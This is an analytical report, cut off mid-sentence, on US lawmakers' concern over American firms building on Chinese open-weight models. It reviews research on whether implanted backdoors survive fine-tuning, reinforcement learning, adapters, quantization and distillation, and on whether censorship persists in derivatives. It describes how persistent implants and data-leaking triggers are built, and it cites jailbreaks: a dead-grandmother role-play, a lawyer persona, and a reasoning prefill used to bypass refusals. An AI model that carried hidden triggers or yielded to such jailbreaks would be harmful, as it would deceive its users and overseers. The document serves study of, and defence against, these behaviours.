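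The chairmen's tone was milder by July, when they acknowledged in their letter to DoorDash that American companies may choose Chinese models for competitive capabilities, lower costs and greater customization (House Select Committee on China, *House Committees Investigate DoorDash's Use of Chinese AI*, 2026). According to the November report, cost is a major part of the appeal, and American models can cost up to 30 times as much per token. That comparison uses the prices of paid interfaces. Uren notes that the committees did not evaluate the cost of hosting open-weight models on private infrastructure.

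Much of the evidence of danger in the committees' report concerns what attackers can do with Chinese models. According to Bot Mutiny, the committees cite an assessment that Zhipu's newest model can build complete cyberattack tools without help. Stripping its safeguards cost an estimated $4,400 and cut its refusal rate from about 95% to between 3% and 6%. The chairmen also describe break-ins at several South Korean banks in which the attacker reportedly used a tool powered by a DeepSeek model. These problems are serious, but attackers would still have their models if Airbnb stopped using Qwen.

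The committees also found a Chinese military tender for a cyber training facility that required DeepSeek. This suggests the military finds DeepSeek useful, but it is not evidence that anyone tampered with the weights American companies download.

Uren finds the security claims vague and is reassured that companies such as DoorDash already treat model outputs with suspicion. Mark Montgomery of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies is much less confident, and expects companies to "ignore security and safety issues in pursuit of a lower front end cost" (Smalley 2026, *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*). DoorDash's statement counts against the idea that all companies will do this, but it is one company's description of its own precautions to the lawmakers investigating it, and nobody outside the company has published a test of whether those precautions work.

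Despite his criticism, Uren agrees with the report overall. He thinks the larger danger is that Chinese models are good enough and so much cheaper that American laboratories can't compete. That would be a concern even if every Chinese publisher were honest, and even a perfect audit of the weights for backdoors would not reduce it.

The companies have said little publicly since the report came out. Airbnb declined to comment to CNBC, and Cursor, SpaceX and DoorDash did not respond, according to UA.News' *Cursor considers phasing out Chinese AI models*. DoorDash had said in August that it supported American leadership in AI, used the technology safely and responsibly, and was willing to work with lawmakers, according to Sama News' *الكونغرس الأميركي يستدعي DoorDash للتحقيق باستخدامها نماذج ذكاء اصطناعي صينية*.

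Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax did not immediately respond when Jones asked about the inquiry in April. The most direct Chinese reply came from state media after the letter to DoorDash. The Global Times' *US lawmakers’ request for information from DoorDash* (2026) quoted Chinese industry experts who called the request politically driven and warned that it would raise costs for American companies and consumers. The warning about costs is plausible given DoorDash's account of its savings, but it doesn't address the security question.

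The Trump administration is considering requiring American companies to publicly report their use of Chinese models, according to Reuters' *SpaceX's Cursor weighs phasing out Chinese AI models over geopolitical risk*. The aim is to discourage reliance on the models without imposing new restrictions. Unlike a voluntary inquiry into three well-known cases, the rule would cover companies that have not yet disclosed their use. Like a survey, it would still miss Chinese models that suppliers had not disclosed to their customers.

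## Experiments on whether implanted behavior survives further training

Before releasing Composer 2, Anysphere put its base model, Kimi K2.5, through continued pretraining, a short round of supervised fine-tuning and large-scale reinforcement learning. *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (Zhan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) cites this as an example of how companies turn other developers' models into agents. If Moonshot had implanted a behavior in Kimi, which nobody has shown, the risk to Cursor's customers would depend on whether the behavior survived this training. An outsider can't test that without knowing the trigger, so researchers implant their own behaviors in open-weight models, train the models further and measure how much of the behavior remains.

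Much of the concern dates from *Sleeper Agents*, a 2024 paper by Hubinger and colleagues. As Zhan and colleagues summarize it, models trained to write vulnerable code in response to a trigger kept doing so after reinforcement learning that rewarded helpful, honest and harmless answers. Later experiments show, however, that fine-tuning on clean examples often removes most of a simple implant, though an implant designed to persist can survive almost intact.

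### Measuring survival

Most of the experiments follow the same steps:

1. Train a model, or edit its weights, so that it gives a chosen output when a trigger is present. The output is harmless or simulated, such as a canned refusal or a data leak inside a test environment.
2. Check that the behavior appears with the trigger and not without it.
3. Train the model further on clean data, which contains neither the trigger nor the behavior.
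4. Present the trigger again and count how often the behavior appears.

Step 4 gives the survival rate. Some papers also report the rate after clean training divided by the rate before it, which can mislead. In *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs*, Cui, Han and colleagues (2026) edited the weights of Qwen2.5-1.5B so that it showed a behavior in 53% of triggered trials. After clean fine-tuning, the figure was 54%. They report this as 100% persistence, although the behavior was absent from almost half of the trials. The 54% is the figure to use in the harm formula.

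### Fine-tuning on clean examples

Simple implanted behaviors usually fade with further training. Zhan and colleagues trained three of Alibaba's coding models, with 3, 7 and 30 billion parameters, to issue a data-stealing command in response to a trigger, and all three did so in every trial. They then fine-tuned the models on 5,000 clean records of agents fixing software. The rate fell to 8% in the smallest model, 20% in the 7-billion-parameter model and 7% in the largest. Further training on the same data did not bring the 7-billion-parameter model's rate to zero.

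Cui and colleagues found even larger losses in two of three smaller models. They implanted a canned refusal in the task of labeling text as positive or negative, then fine-tuned the models on clean examples of the same task. The refusal rate for their simplest implant fell from 46% to 0% in Qwen2.5-1.5B and from 87% to 4% in Llama-3.2-1B. In Qwen2.5-0.5B it fell only from 100% to 70%, but a second round of training, on mathematics and programming, brought it below 30%.

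Training for an unrelated task doesn't reliably remove an implant either. In *MetaBackdoor*, Wen, Russinovich and colleagues (2026) used a programming dataset to teach a model to reveal the hidden instructions that a company gives it. They then fine-tuned the model, apparently Google's Gemma-3-4B, to sort news articles by topic. It still revealed the instructions in about 40% of triggered trials. It sorted clean articles almost as well as a model fine-tuned from a clean base (91.55% against 91.68%), so an accuracy test would not have exposed the implant.

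In *Malice in Agentland*, Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025) found the highest survival rates for implants with no special preparation. They trained agents to leak user information and then fine-tuned them on clean examples. After 1,000 to 5,000 of these examples, Qwen2.5 models with 3 billion and 7 billion parameters still leaked data in more than 90% of triggered customer service tasks. In a web browsing test, the rate stayed at 100%, even though the clean data came from the same source as the data used for implanting.

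The customer service result is less striking than it looks. The tests were about airline bookings, but only 70 of the clean examples covered these, whether the full set had 1,000 or 5,000. The rest were general examples of using software tools, so adding more of them gave the model little practice at what was tested. This can't explain the web result.

Different scoring methods may explain much of the gap between the two agent studies. Zhan and colleagues scored one response per trial, whereas Boisvert and colleagues counted a task as a leak if the agent leaked data at any point. If an agent met the trigger ten times during a task and had an independent 20% chance of leaking each time, it would leak in 89% of tasks (1 − 0.8¹⁰). The studies also used different clean data and behaviors, and neither isolates the cause of the gap. A survival rate is therefore meaningful only if readers know whether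 it counts responses or tasks, and the harm formula must use the same unit for the trigger's frequency.

Implanted behavior survives more often when the implanter prepares for the customer's training. Zhan and colleagues refined their implants before the clean fine-tuning, without access to the clean data. This raised the survival rate in the 7-billion-parameter model from 20% to 74%. The rates were 21% in the smallest model and 37% in the largest. Survival also depended on where the trigger appeared. When it came at the earliest possible point in a task, the 7-billion-parameter model's rates were only 2% for the simple implant and 34% for the refined one.

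Cui and colleagues' own optimized implant did better still, with a survival rate of 99% or 100% in all three models through both rounds of training. But they had mixed clean examples of the original labeling task into the second round, as developers often do to stop a model from forgetting an old skill. These examples apparently helped preserve the implant as well as the skill. When they were left out for Qwen2.5-1.5B, the survival rate was 67%, and accuracy on the labeling task was 81% instead of 88%.

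### Reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning on ordinary tasks has removed very little of the implanted behavior. After the clean fine-tuning, Zhan and colleagues trained their models on 1,600 software tasks with GRPO, a method in which the model attempts each task several times and is trained to favor the attempts that score above average. Among the simple implants, one rate fell from 8% to 7%, one stayed at 20% and one rose from 7% to 8%. None of the refined implants' rates changed by more than two percentage points.

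In the test with the earliest trigger, two rates rose, from 6% to 12% in the largest model and from 34% to 42% in the 7-billion-parameter model with the refined implant. Each rate comes from 100 trials, so changes of this size could easily be due to chance, and the researchers say they have not settled whether the increases are reproducible. *Sleeper Agents* also reported a slight increase in one configuration and considered both noise and improved ability as explanations. There is much better evidence that reinforcement learning leaves implants in place than that it strengthens them.

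Boisvert and colleagues got a similar result without any clean fine-tuning beforehand. Three passes over 200 clean customer service tasks raised the agent's success rate from 35.4% to 45.3%, while its leak rate went from 99.7% to 99.6%.

This is expected, since reinforcement learning can only discourage what a model does during training, and a well-hidden behavior doesn't appear there because its trigger is absent. Even if the trigger appeared, a score based only on finishing the task would not penalize an agent that leaked data and then finished. Training that also checked each action for leaks might do better, but only if the trigger appeared during training.

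### Implants from pretraining

A model's publisher can implant a behavior much earlier than a stranger who tampers with the finished model. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) studied this case in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. They trained models with the Qwen3 architecture and 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from scratch on 100 billion tokens. A small part of the training text taught the models to run an outsider's code in response to a trigger. The researchers then used only clean data to turn the models into agents, through supervised fine-tuning, preference training on pairs of better and worse answers, and reinforcement learning.

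For a trigger that could occur naturally in an agent's work, the 4-billion-parameter model scored 92.0% after fine-tuning, 91.3% after preference training and 92.7% after reinforcement learning. For a string that never occurs in ordinary text, the corresponding scores were 13.1%, 13.8% and 10.5%.

These scores are not comparable with the others in this section because Hu and colleagues made 32 attempts at each prompt and counted a success if the behavior appeared in any of them. If every attempt had the same chance p of success, the score would be:

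score = 1 − (1 − p)³²

A score of 92.7% then corresponds to p of about 8%, and a score of 10.5% to about 0.3%. If some prompts bring out the behavior more readily than others, the true average per attempt is higher. The measure makes sense for an attacker who needs to succeed only once, but it should not be used in the harm formula as a rate per use.

Clean fine-tuning revealed this implant more than it weakened it. The raw models rarely showed the behavior because they had not yet learned the format of an agent's conversation, and it appeared once they had. A customer who tested only the raw base model could have missed it. Ordinary benchmarks would not have helped, since the poisoned models' average scores were within one point of a clean model's at every size.

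*Train Once, Answer All* (2025) cites an earlier experiment in which an implanted behavior that disrupts a model's answers survived later training, even though only one part in 100,000 of the pretraining data was poisoned.

Evidence on long continued pretraining is more limited. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) reports a test on Pythia-6.9B, an open research model. The researchers took a version from near the end of its original training, implanted a behavior with five batches of data and then resumed clean training. The attack's success rate fell roughly with the logarithm of the amount of clean training, meaning that each tenfold increase lowered it by about the same number of percentage points.

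That pattern suggests that modest amounts of clean data achieve most of the effect possible with little compute. But the implant was added at batch 142,000 of 143,000, so the clean training covered less than 1% of the original run. The result is therefore weak evidence about models that developers have trained on hundreds of billions of additional tokens. The implant was also small compared with what a publisher could spread through an entire pretraining run.

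### Adapters, merging and quantization

Adapters account for about 70% of the derivatives that declare Qwen as their base, so their effect matters more than that of any other method here. An adapter leaves the base weights unchanged, so it can suppress an implanted behavior only while it is attached.

Cui and colleagues froze part of Qwen2.5-1.5B during the training on mathematics and programming. Their optimized implant stayed at 100%, compared with 67% when every weight could change and no old examples were mixed in. The partly frozen model scored 9.8% on programming instead of 45.8%, though it did better at mathematics. Wen and colleagues instead used adapters to implant a behavior in Gemma-3-4B, and adapters of three sizes all produced it in 100% of triggered trials. A downloaded adapter can therefore introduce a backdoor, but this result doesn't show how well an adapter suppresses one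 already in the base model.

None of these experiments measured whether implanted behavior survives a merge of two fine-tuned models, but the arithmetic suggests that merging could restore behavior that fine-tuning had suppressed. Suppose both parents come from the same compromised base, and the two fine-tunings happened to suppress the behavior through different changes to the weights. Averaging the parents' weights keeps all of the base but only half of each suppressing change, so the merged model might show a behavior that neither parent shows. If both parents had suppressed it through the same changes, the average would keep the suppression. Developers who merge models should therefore test the merged model and not rely on tests of its parents.

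Tanveer ran a limited test of whether quantization removes implanted behavior. He edited a few weights in each model to implant a short output, then rounded the model's weights. Only three of the six models he checked (Phi-2, Llama-3.2-3B and Phi-4-mini) produced the exact output before rounding, so the test is informative only for those three. None of them produced it after simulated 4-bit rounding. After 8-bit rounding, Phi-2 still produced part of it.

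Rounding can remove a small edit because it maps nearby values to the same level. In Tanveer's 4-bit method, the gap between levels is one seventh of the largest weight in the matrix. If that weight is 0.7, the levels are 0.1 apart, and an edit that moves another weight from 0.21 to 0.24 disappears because both round to 0.2.

Tanveer did not test common formats such as Q4_K_M, which SentinelLABS found on nearly half of exposed Ollama hosts. These formats use a separate scale for each small block of weights, so they preserve more detail than the rounding he tested. He also cautions that his results don't establish whether the rounded models could still do useful work, so the implanted output might have disappeared because the rounding damaged the whole model. A behavior that ordinary training had spread across many weights might also be harder to remove by rounding than a few edits, and a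 publisher could check that an implant survived the popular formats before releasing the model. Until someone runs such tests on native formats, it is safer to assume that a quantized copy keeps most of what is in the original.

### Why some implants survive and others fade

Clean training corrects a model only on the inputs it contains, so if the trigger never appears, the model's response to it is not corrected. In two failed versions of Zhan and colleagues' refinement, the 7-billion-parameter model issued the malicious command in 99% and 87% of trials without the trigger. Clean fine-tuning reduced both rates to 0% within the first pass over the data. The two versions differed from the successful one in other ways too, but it makes sense that a behavior that appears everywhere is easy to train away, because nearly every clean example contradicts it.

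Implants can still fade without direct correction because the same weights serve both clean and triggered inputs. Zhan and colleagues describe the effect of one small step of clean training with an approximation:

L(after) ≈ L(before) − η (g_b · g_c)

L is the implant's loss, which is low when the model is likely to give the implanted output in response to the trigger. η is the learning rate, which sets the size of each step. The gradients g_b and g_c each have one number per weight. g_b is the direction of change that increases the loss fastest on triggered inputs, and g_c is the same for clean inputs. Clean training moves the weights against g_c, which strengthens the implant by lowering its loss if g_b · g_c is positive and weakens it if the product is negative.

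For the simple implants, the product was negative in all three models, which fits their rapid decline. Refining the implants made the product slightly positive and lowered the starting loss. In a separate comparison of implants whose product was close to zero, the weakest survived fine-tuning in 23% of trials and the strongest in up to 95%.

The equation describes a single step, but fine-tuning takes thousands, and the gradients change along the way. Cui and colleagues report a case where the sign alone would mislead, in which the gradients for their simplest implant had a positive similarity of 0.20 to those of the clean task, yet the implant's rate fell from 100% to 70%. They computed gradients only at the model's last layer, not for all its weights, so the two measures differ. Both studies still found that implants survived better when the gradients agreed more closely.

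### Fingerprints that developers implant on purpose

Some developers implant behaviors for a legitimate purpose, to identify products that use their weights. The weight comparisons described earlier use fingerprints that a model already has, but a developer can also add one by training the model to give an unusual answer to a secret question. This is technically a backdoor with a harmless output. If a rival's product gives the same answer, it probably contains the developer's weights.

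A fingerprint that disappeared during the first fine-tuning would be useless as proof of ownership, so developers test whether fingerprints persist and have good reason to discard designs that don't. Reported persistence rates for fingerprints should therefore be compared with those for other implants built to persist, not with those for simple ones. A fingerprint can also succeed more easily than an attack, because an owner can implant many secret questions and needs only a few to survive, whereas an attacker may need one particular behavior to work in one particular place.

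Work on fingerprints makes it more plausible that a publisher could implant a behavior that survives further training, since making a fingerprint last is much the same engineering problem. It is not evidence that a publisher has implanted a harmful behavior. A fingerprint in a Chinese model could be there to catch companies that use the model without credit.

### How far the results reach

The largest model in the fine-tuning experiments has 30 billion parameters, far fewer than DeepSeek-V3 or Kimi K2.5, and the effect of size is unclear. In Hu and colleagues' study, the final score for the naturally occurring trigger rose with model size, from 13.1% to 51.9% to 92.7%. They suggest that larger models retain rare associations better through later training. Zhan and colleagues found no such trend, and Cui and colleagues' simplest implant survived best in their smallest model. Any extrapolation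 from these results to a model with hundreds of billions of parameters would be a guess.

The implant also badly damaged the 30-billion-parameter model, which solved 101 of 300 software tasks beforehand and 20 afterwards. A publisher could hardly release a model with that much damage, and a customer would notice. Hu and colleagues' poisoned models performed normally, so the damage isn't inevitable, and a result that depends on such a damaged model is a poor guide to a competent publisher's implant.

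Commercial training may also be much longer than the training in the experiments. Zhan and colleagues ran 3,000 fine-tuning updates and 150 steps of reinforcement learning, and they leave open whether longer or different training could remove the implanted behavior. Anysphere's pipeline included all the stages studied here and probably used far more data. By contrast, when a small firm trains an adapter on a few thousand examples, its training is close to that in the experiments, or lighter.

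A publisher that wanted an implant to last would presumably optimize for persistence, so the higher rates are more relevant to that threat. It could also test different versions against common kinds of fine-tuning and release the one whose implant survived best, though it would not know each customer's task. Zhan and colleagues assumed an attacker who knew both the kind of work and the software around the model, which is realistic for a coding model but less so for a general one.

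Published results probably overstate how easily implants survive, because a method whose effect lasts makes a better paper and researchers can leave failures unreported. Some failures do appear as points of comparison, such as the 0% from Cui and colleagues. But researchers have less reason to perfect a rival method than their own, and that implant had worked in only 46% of trials before further training. Tanveer is unusually open about failures. In his main attempts to implant a short output by editing weights, only 8 of 18 models produced it exactly, even before any further training. Some of the others did so when he changed the settings, so a failed attempt doesn't mean that a model is immune.

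A company can't easily tell which of these cases applies to its own model. Boisvert and colleagues tried a detector that looks for unusual activity related to the changes from fine-tuning. It caught every triggered task but also flagged 97% of the clean customer service tasks and all the clean web tasks. Cui and colleagues had better results with another detector, which caught 99% of triggered inputs and wrongly flagged 10% of clean ones. At Airbnb's volume of about 330,000 items a day, that error rate would still produce about 33,000 false alarms daily.

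The table gives the survival rates from the main tests in these studies. "Not measured" refers to these studies only.

| Operation | Simple implants | Implants built to persist | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on similar tasks | 0% to 100% | 21% to 100% | Cui and colleagues; Zhan and colleagues; Boisvert and colleagues |
| Fine-tuning on different tasks | 0% to more than 90% | 67% to 100% | Cui and colleagues; Wen and colleagues; Boisvert and colleagues |
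| Adapter tuning | Not measured | 100% in a related test with part of one model frozen | Cui and colleagues |
| Reinforcement learning | 7% to 99.6%, almost the same as before this stage | 22% to 76%, almost the same as before this stage | Zhan and colleagues; Boisvert and colleagues |
| All clean stages after poisoned pretraining | Mostly lower than for implants built to persist | 2% to 93%, counting any success in 32 attempts | Hu and colleagues |
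| Continued pretraining | Slow decline without full removal, in one model | Not measured | *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* |
| Merging | Not measured | Not measured | None |
| Quantization to 4 bits | Exact output in 0 of 3 models, simulated rounding only | Not measured | Tanveer |

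## Tests of released derivatives for traits of their Chinese base

The survival experiments used behaviors that researchers had implanted. Testing released derivatives can show whether traits also survive under commercial conditions, provided the base model has a distinctive trait that its publisher shaped and that anyone can test for. Political censorship is the obvious trait to test. A tester who knows how DeepSeek-R1 answers questions about Taiwan can ask a product built on R1 the same questions and see how much of the original response remains.

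Because this censorship is a known trait and not a backdoor, finding it in a derivative suggests only that something DeepSeek or Alibaba trained into the weights has reached another company's product. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) raises the concern that DeepSeek's restrictions can pass into downstream products without users noticing.

### Choosing questions that identify the base

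A refusal suggests a Chinese base only if other models would have answered the same prompt. In *R1dacted*, Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) found that OpenAI's o3-mini-high censored about 83% of an existing set of 1,156 prompts on topics sensitive in China, because many of the prompts asked for something harmful. They therefore gathered new questions from Reddit, Twitter and GPT-4o, dropped any that one of three American models flagged as unsafe, and kept those that R1 censored. This left 10,030 English prompts.

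In 97.3% of these cases, R1 skipped its usual written reasoning and gave a stock answer favorable to China. It refused outright in only 2.7%, so a test that counts only refusals would miss nearly all of these cases.

Censorship also differs between checkpoints from the same publisher. DeepSeek-V3, which contributed to R1's training, censored 13.4% of the same prompts. The comparison is biased because the researchers selected the prompts based on R1's censorship, but the difference still means that the right baseline for a product built on V3 is V3 rather than R1.

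Testing a publisher's own app can also mislead. In *Guided Intelligence*, Colville, Yang and colleagues put the same questions to the downloadable weights of Kimi-K2-Thinking and to Moonshot's website. The downloaded model stayed close to the Chinese government's positions. The website's version, which could search the internet, gave balanced answers to some questions but cut other answers off partway with a refusal message. A company that builds on Kimi gets the weights without the website's search tool or filter.

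### How Perplexity retrained R1

In February 2025 the San Francisco search company Perplexity released R1 1776, a version of R1 retrained to remove the censorship. The Decoder's *Perplexity AI removes Chinese censorship from Deepseek R1* describes the process. Perplexity identified about 300 censored topics, built a multilingual system to detect censorship, and collected 40,000 user prompts that had triggered it. It then trained R1 further on factual answers to such prompts. The company said that finding accurate, well-reasoned answers was one of the hardest parts, but it has not disclosed its exact sources.

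Perplexity tested R1 1776, its derivative of DeepSeek's R1, on more than 1,000 examples in several languages, using human annotators and AI judges to look for evasive or sanitized answers. In the model card, *R1 1776*, Perplexity says that the model reasons as well as R1. The card for a smaller version, *R1 1776 Distill Llama 70B*, reports scores before and after Perplexity's training. This version started from a Llama model that DeepSeek had trained on R1's outputs. Its "China Censorship" score fell from 80.53 to 0.2, while its score on the mathematics test MATH-500 went from 94.5 to 94.8.

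Outside testing supports the claim that R1 1776 is uncensored, at least in English. Naseh and colleagues sent it 10,030 prompts through Perplexity's paid interface, and the model censored none of them.

That zero doesn't rule out slanted answers, because the researchers counted only refusals and stock statements. Their definition makes a large difference. They found censorship on 0.15% of their prompts for the Llama model that Perplexity scored at 80.53 before retraining. The two tests used different questions, and Perplexity's also counted answers that were merely "overly sanitized".

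Naseh and colleagues also got R1 to answer without retraining it, by starting its reasoning with the words "Okay, the user is asking" and repeating them if necessary. R1 then answered 97.86% of the prompts in full. GPT-4.1 judged these answers more factually accurate than R1 1776's by 58% to 42%, and OpenAI's o3 did so by 62.5% to 37.5%. Each pair of figures sums to 100%, so they appear to be preferences between two answers, not the share of answers that were correct.

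Much of the information R1 withheld was evidently still in the model, so DeepSeek's training had suppressed the answers without erasing them. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) similarly describes R1's censorship as neither a removable layer over a neutral model nor an unchangeable part of it.

### Refusals that came back

Perplexity's retraining may also have suppressed the refusals without erasing them, because rounding the weights to 8 bits brought some of them back. In *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models*, Rager, Wendler and colleagues (2025) started a model's reasoning with a phrase about remembering a list of forbidden topics, so that the model continued the list. They checked separately whether the model refused requests about each topic, then used the refused topics to prompt for more. In their test of the 70-billion-parameter R1 1776, an 8-bit copy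 refused ten clusters of topics sensitive to the Chinese Communist Party, none of which the 16-bit original refused.

The same fault affected paying customers. A Perplexity engineer confirmed that the company's interface ran a quantized version of the model, although the company had evaluated an unquantized version during development. Perplexity had fixed this by 8 April 2025, according to Rager and colleagues. The fix would not have changed quantized copies made by other people. The smaller model's Hugging Face page lists 18 such copies.

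A forum post, *The “uncensored” Perplexity-R1-1776 becomes censored again after quantizing*, speculates that Perplexity's change was fragile enough for rounding errors to break it. The arithmetic makes this plausible. With 8 bits instead of 4, the levels in the earlier rounding example would be about 0.0055 apart instead of 0.1. If retraining moved a weight by 0.002, there would be roughly a 64% chance that the old and new values round to the same level, which cancels the change, and a 36% chance that they round to neighboring levels, which makes the change almost three times its original size. A behavior that depends on many small, coordinated changes could fail under rounding errors of this size.

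Rounding removed small implants in Tanveer's tests, but here it seems to have undone a repair and left the publisher's trait in place. It isn't a reliable way to clean a model, because it may damage whichever trained changes are more fragile. This is only one model, though, and the full-size R1 1776 could respond differently.

The evidence on other languages is weaker. The China Media Project (2025), a research group that studies Chinese media, tried the free version of R1 1776 and found that it gave more nuanced answers to most contentious questions in English but largely unchanged ones in Chinese. In Chinese, it still called Taiwan an inalienable part of China and defended the government's record in Xinjiang. These tests date from early March 2025, before the fix, so quantization may be part of the cause. Quantization is unlikely to be the whole cause, because Rager and colleagues found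 that the 8-bit copy's censorship returned in English as well.

*The model's output remains censored by CCP when using Chinese for dialogue*, a post by the Hugging Face user iliang, complains of a similar answer about Taiwan. The post rests on a single question, and the reasoning in it also notes that Taiwan has its own territory, population and government. Naseh and colleagues' clean result doesn't settle whether the model censors answers in Chinese, because their prompts were in English. Running Chinese translations of those prompts on the unquantized model would settle it.

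### Derivatives trained for something else

Most developers who build on Qwen or DeepSeek are not trying to change the model's politics. In a study for the China Media Project, with funding from Sweden's Psychological Defence Agency, Colville and colleagues tested models from ten companies, including Chinese originals and derivatives. They found none completely free of official Chinese framing.

One derivative came from Abeja, a Japanese company that adapts Qwen2.5 for use in factories and offices. The testers asked it three times in Japanese about human rights in Xinjiang, and each time its answer included both the allegations and the Chinese government's denials. One answer also included statements that Alibaba Cloud had developed the model and that the model was inclined to support the Chinese government's position. The mention of Alibaba is better evidence of inheritance than the political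 content, which a model could have learned from ordinary web pages.

NurAI, a Malaysian chatbot for Muslim users, runs on a model built from DeepSeek-V3. It gave a balanced reply to an English question about Taiwan's history "as its own country", but when the testers typed "it's" instead of "its", it answered that Taiwan had been part of China since ancient times. The apostrophe worked like a trigger, but there is no sign that anyone planned it. NurAI's makers had probably trained it on few misspelled questions, so their changes to the base model had less effect on its answers to them.

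Bespoke-Stratos-32B, from the Californian start-up Bespoke Labs, also generated emphatic claims in both English and Chinese that Taiwan is Chinese territory. This is a less clear case of inheritance through weights, because Bespoke Labs used both Qwen and DeepSeek for its models. The trait could have come from Qwen's weights or from text generated by DeepSeek's R1.

These tests are qualitative, with three attempts per question, so they show that the trait can persist but don't give a rate to compare with Naseh and colleagues' percentages. A better study would ask several hundred questions of each derivative, its exact parent and a non-Chinese model with the same additional training. The non-Chinese model would show how much of the trait comes from the additional training or from general web text.

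Training a model for another purpose can shift its political leanings. *A Detailed Factor Analysis for the Political Compass Test* (2025) compares a base model with versions fine-tuned on eight datasets, some of them political. Average scores on both the social and the economic scale changed significantly, even with methods that alter few parameters. But a model's scores on these scales can change while it still repeats the Chinese government's position on Xinjiang.

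Poor resistance to jailbreaks sometimes carries over as well. A well-known trick, in which the user asks the model to play a dead grandmother, got dangerous instructions out of both Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Abeja's model. It worked on DeepSeek but not on NurAI. NurAI did comply with a user posing as a lawyer, a prompt that Kimi-K2-Thinking, ChatGPT and Claude all rejected. The grandmother trick once worked on ChatGPT too, so its success on a model doesn't show that the model has a Chinese base. The Booz Allen figure on code vulnerabilities is for Qwen itself and can't be extended to its derivatives without testing them.

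In the cases examined so far, the political trait persists by default. Some companies don't try to remove it. According to the China Media Project, Nvidia offered R1 to businesses with no sign of retraining and said in its product information that developers were responsible for adapting the model. Others remove only part of the trait. Developers have published "abliterated" versions of DeepSeek, altered to stop refusals, but Colville and colleagues report that these still gave answers with official framing. Perplexity removed much more of the trait using 40,000 prompts, but a small firm building a customer service bot would have little reason to collect that much data.

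### From visible traits to hidden ones

One could argue from these audits that a hidden behavior would survive in derivatives at least as often as the visible political trait does. Developers who train a model for an unrelated task usually leave the political trait in place, even though anyone can find it. They would have even less reason to train against a behavior they didn't know about, and their data would rarely contain its trigger.

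The conclusion doesn't follow, because censorship and a backdoor may differ in how firmly training fixed them in the weights. R1's censorship covers hundreds of topics and appears in several languages, so DeepSeek's training probably reinforced it with many examples. A backdoor might depend on one rare phrase and a few hundred examples, and simple implants of this kind often faded in the controlled experiments. A publisher could also design an implant to last. The audits don't show whether a fragile or a durable implant is more likely, so the persistence of censorship is neither a lower nor an upper limit on the survival rate in the harm formula.

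Some evidence suggests that the two kinds of behavior look alike inside a model. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) took a model they assumed was clean and trained it to imitate a suspect model's internal activity on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts. It learned the suspect's normal processing, but the prompts contained nothing that would teach it the hidden behavior, so the two models should differ most on prompts near the trigger.

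They then ranked 518 groups of test prompts by how much the models differed. On a scale where 1 means the relevant groups came first, a planted "sleeper agent" backdoor scored 0.40, against 0.17 for a random order. Censorship in Qwen2.5 scored 0.54 or 0.30, depending on how the researchers measured the difference, against 0.16 for a random order. Both behaviors apparently involve processing that ordinary prompts don't trigger. This is a reason to practice detecting hidden behaviors on censorship, but it doesn't show that the two survive retraining equally well.

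The method also needs a clean second model. Comparing a Qwen derivative with the Qwen checkpoint it came from would probably miss anything Alibaba had implanted, because both models would contain it. A model from an unrelated publisher would be a safer choice.

Models can also share political traits without sharing weights. A study by Hannah Waight, Eddie Yang and colleagues found that text from government-linked media is widespread in training data and affects models from Anthropic and OpenAI, which express a more positive attitude toward the Chinese government when prompted in Chinese (*State Media Influences LLM Responses*). Fortune (2026) reports that the researchers identified more than three million relevant Chinese-language documents in CulturaX, a public training dataset. A derivative that praises Beijing in Chinese may therefore have picked this up from its developer's own training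 data rather than from its base. R1's tendency to skip its reasoning before a stock answer is better evidence of inheritance, because it is harder to learn from web pages.

Within weeks of the release of DeepSeek's R1, the American company Perplexity removed most of the model's censorship to make R1 1776, and its tests found no loss of reasoning ability. Some people find this reassuring because it suggests that a publisher's influence on downstream products is easy to undo, even in a model with 671 billion parameters. Colville and colleagues describe technology executives and other experts who argued that DeepSeek was essentially safe apart from its "half-baked censorship".

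It is largely true that retraining can remove known traits. But Perplexity had a list of topics, thousands of prompts that triggered the behavior, and a test of whether the training had worked. A developer worried about an unknown trigger has none of these. Even with all three, Perplexity deployed a version in which refusals had returned. It could correct the mistake because people knew what to ask. A model retrained to remove a hidden behavior would pass the same tests whether the behavior was gone, suppressed or untouched.

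## Inheritance through distillation and model-generated training data

A developer can distill a Chinese model by training another model on its answers, without putting any Qwen or DeepSeek weights in the product. Comparing weights or checking declared parent models then won't reveal the connection, but the student model can still inherit traits from the teacher. Some traits are visible in the training text, and a developer who knows what to look for can filter them out. Others pass through statistical patterns that filtering by meaning doesn't remove, though mostly when the teacher and student started from the same base model.

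### Traits visible in the text

As few as ten training examples can pass on political censorship. Naseh and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 1,000 reasoning examples plus some of R1's stock answers about Taiwan. The student censored its answers to 82% of 200 new questions about Taiwan when ten stock answers were added, and to 95.5% when thirty were added. Its scores on three mathematics and science tests stayed within about four percentage points of those of a student trained without the stock answers, so ordinary benchmarks would not have revealed the change.

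The censorship also spread to sensitive topics that the added answers didn't cover. On unrelated science questions, the student more often skipped its written reasoning, as R1 does before a stock answer. A developer who thought to search the data for "Taiwan" could have removed all thirty examples.

Less obvious traits can pass between model families too. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026) describes a Llama-3.2-3B student trained on reasoning written by one of DeepSeek's Qwen-based models. After training, the student's attention concentrated on the same sentences as the teacher's more often than before.

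It is harder to tell whether distilled models inherit social biases. In *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (2026), models distilled from a reasoning teacher gave stereotyped responses to benign prompts 10.5% of the time, compared with 4.9% for ordinary instruction-tuned models. The distilled models may have copied the teacher's biases, but fine-tuning may also have weakened their earlier safety training, which could happen with any teacher.

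### Subliminal learning

In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported that a student can acquire a teacher's trait from data that has nothing to do with it. They called this subliminal learning. Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, repeated the experiment with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct as both teacher and student:

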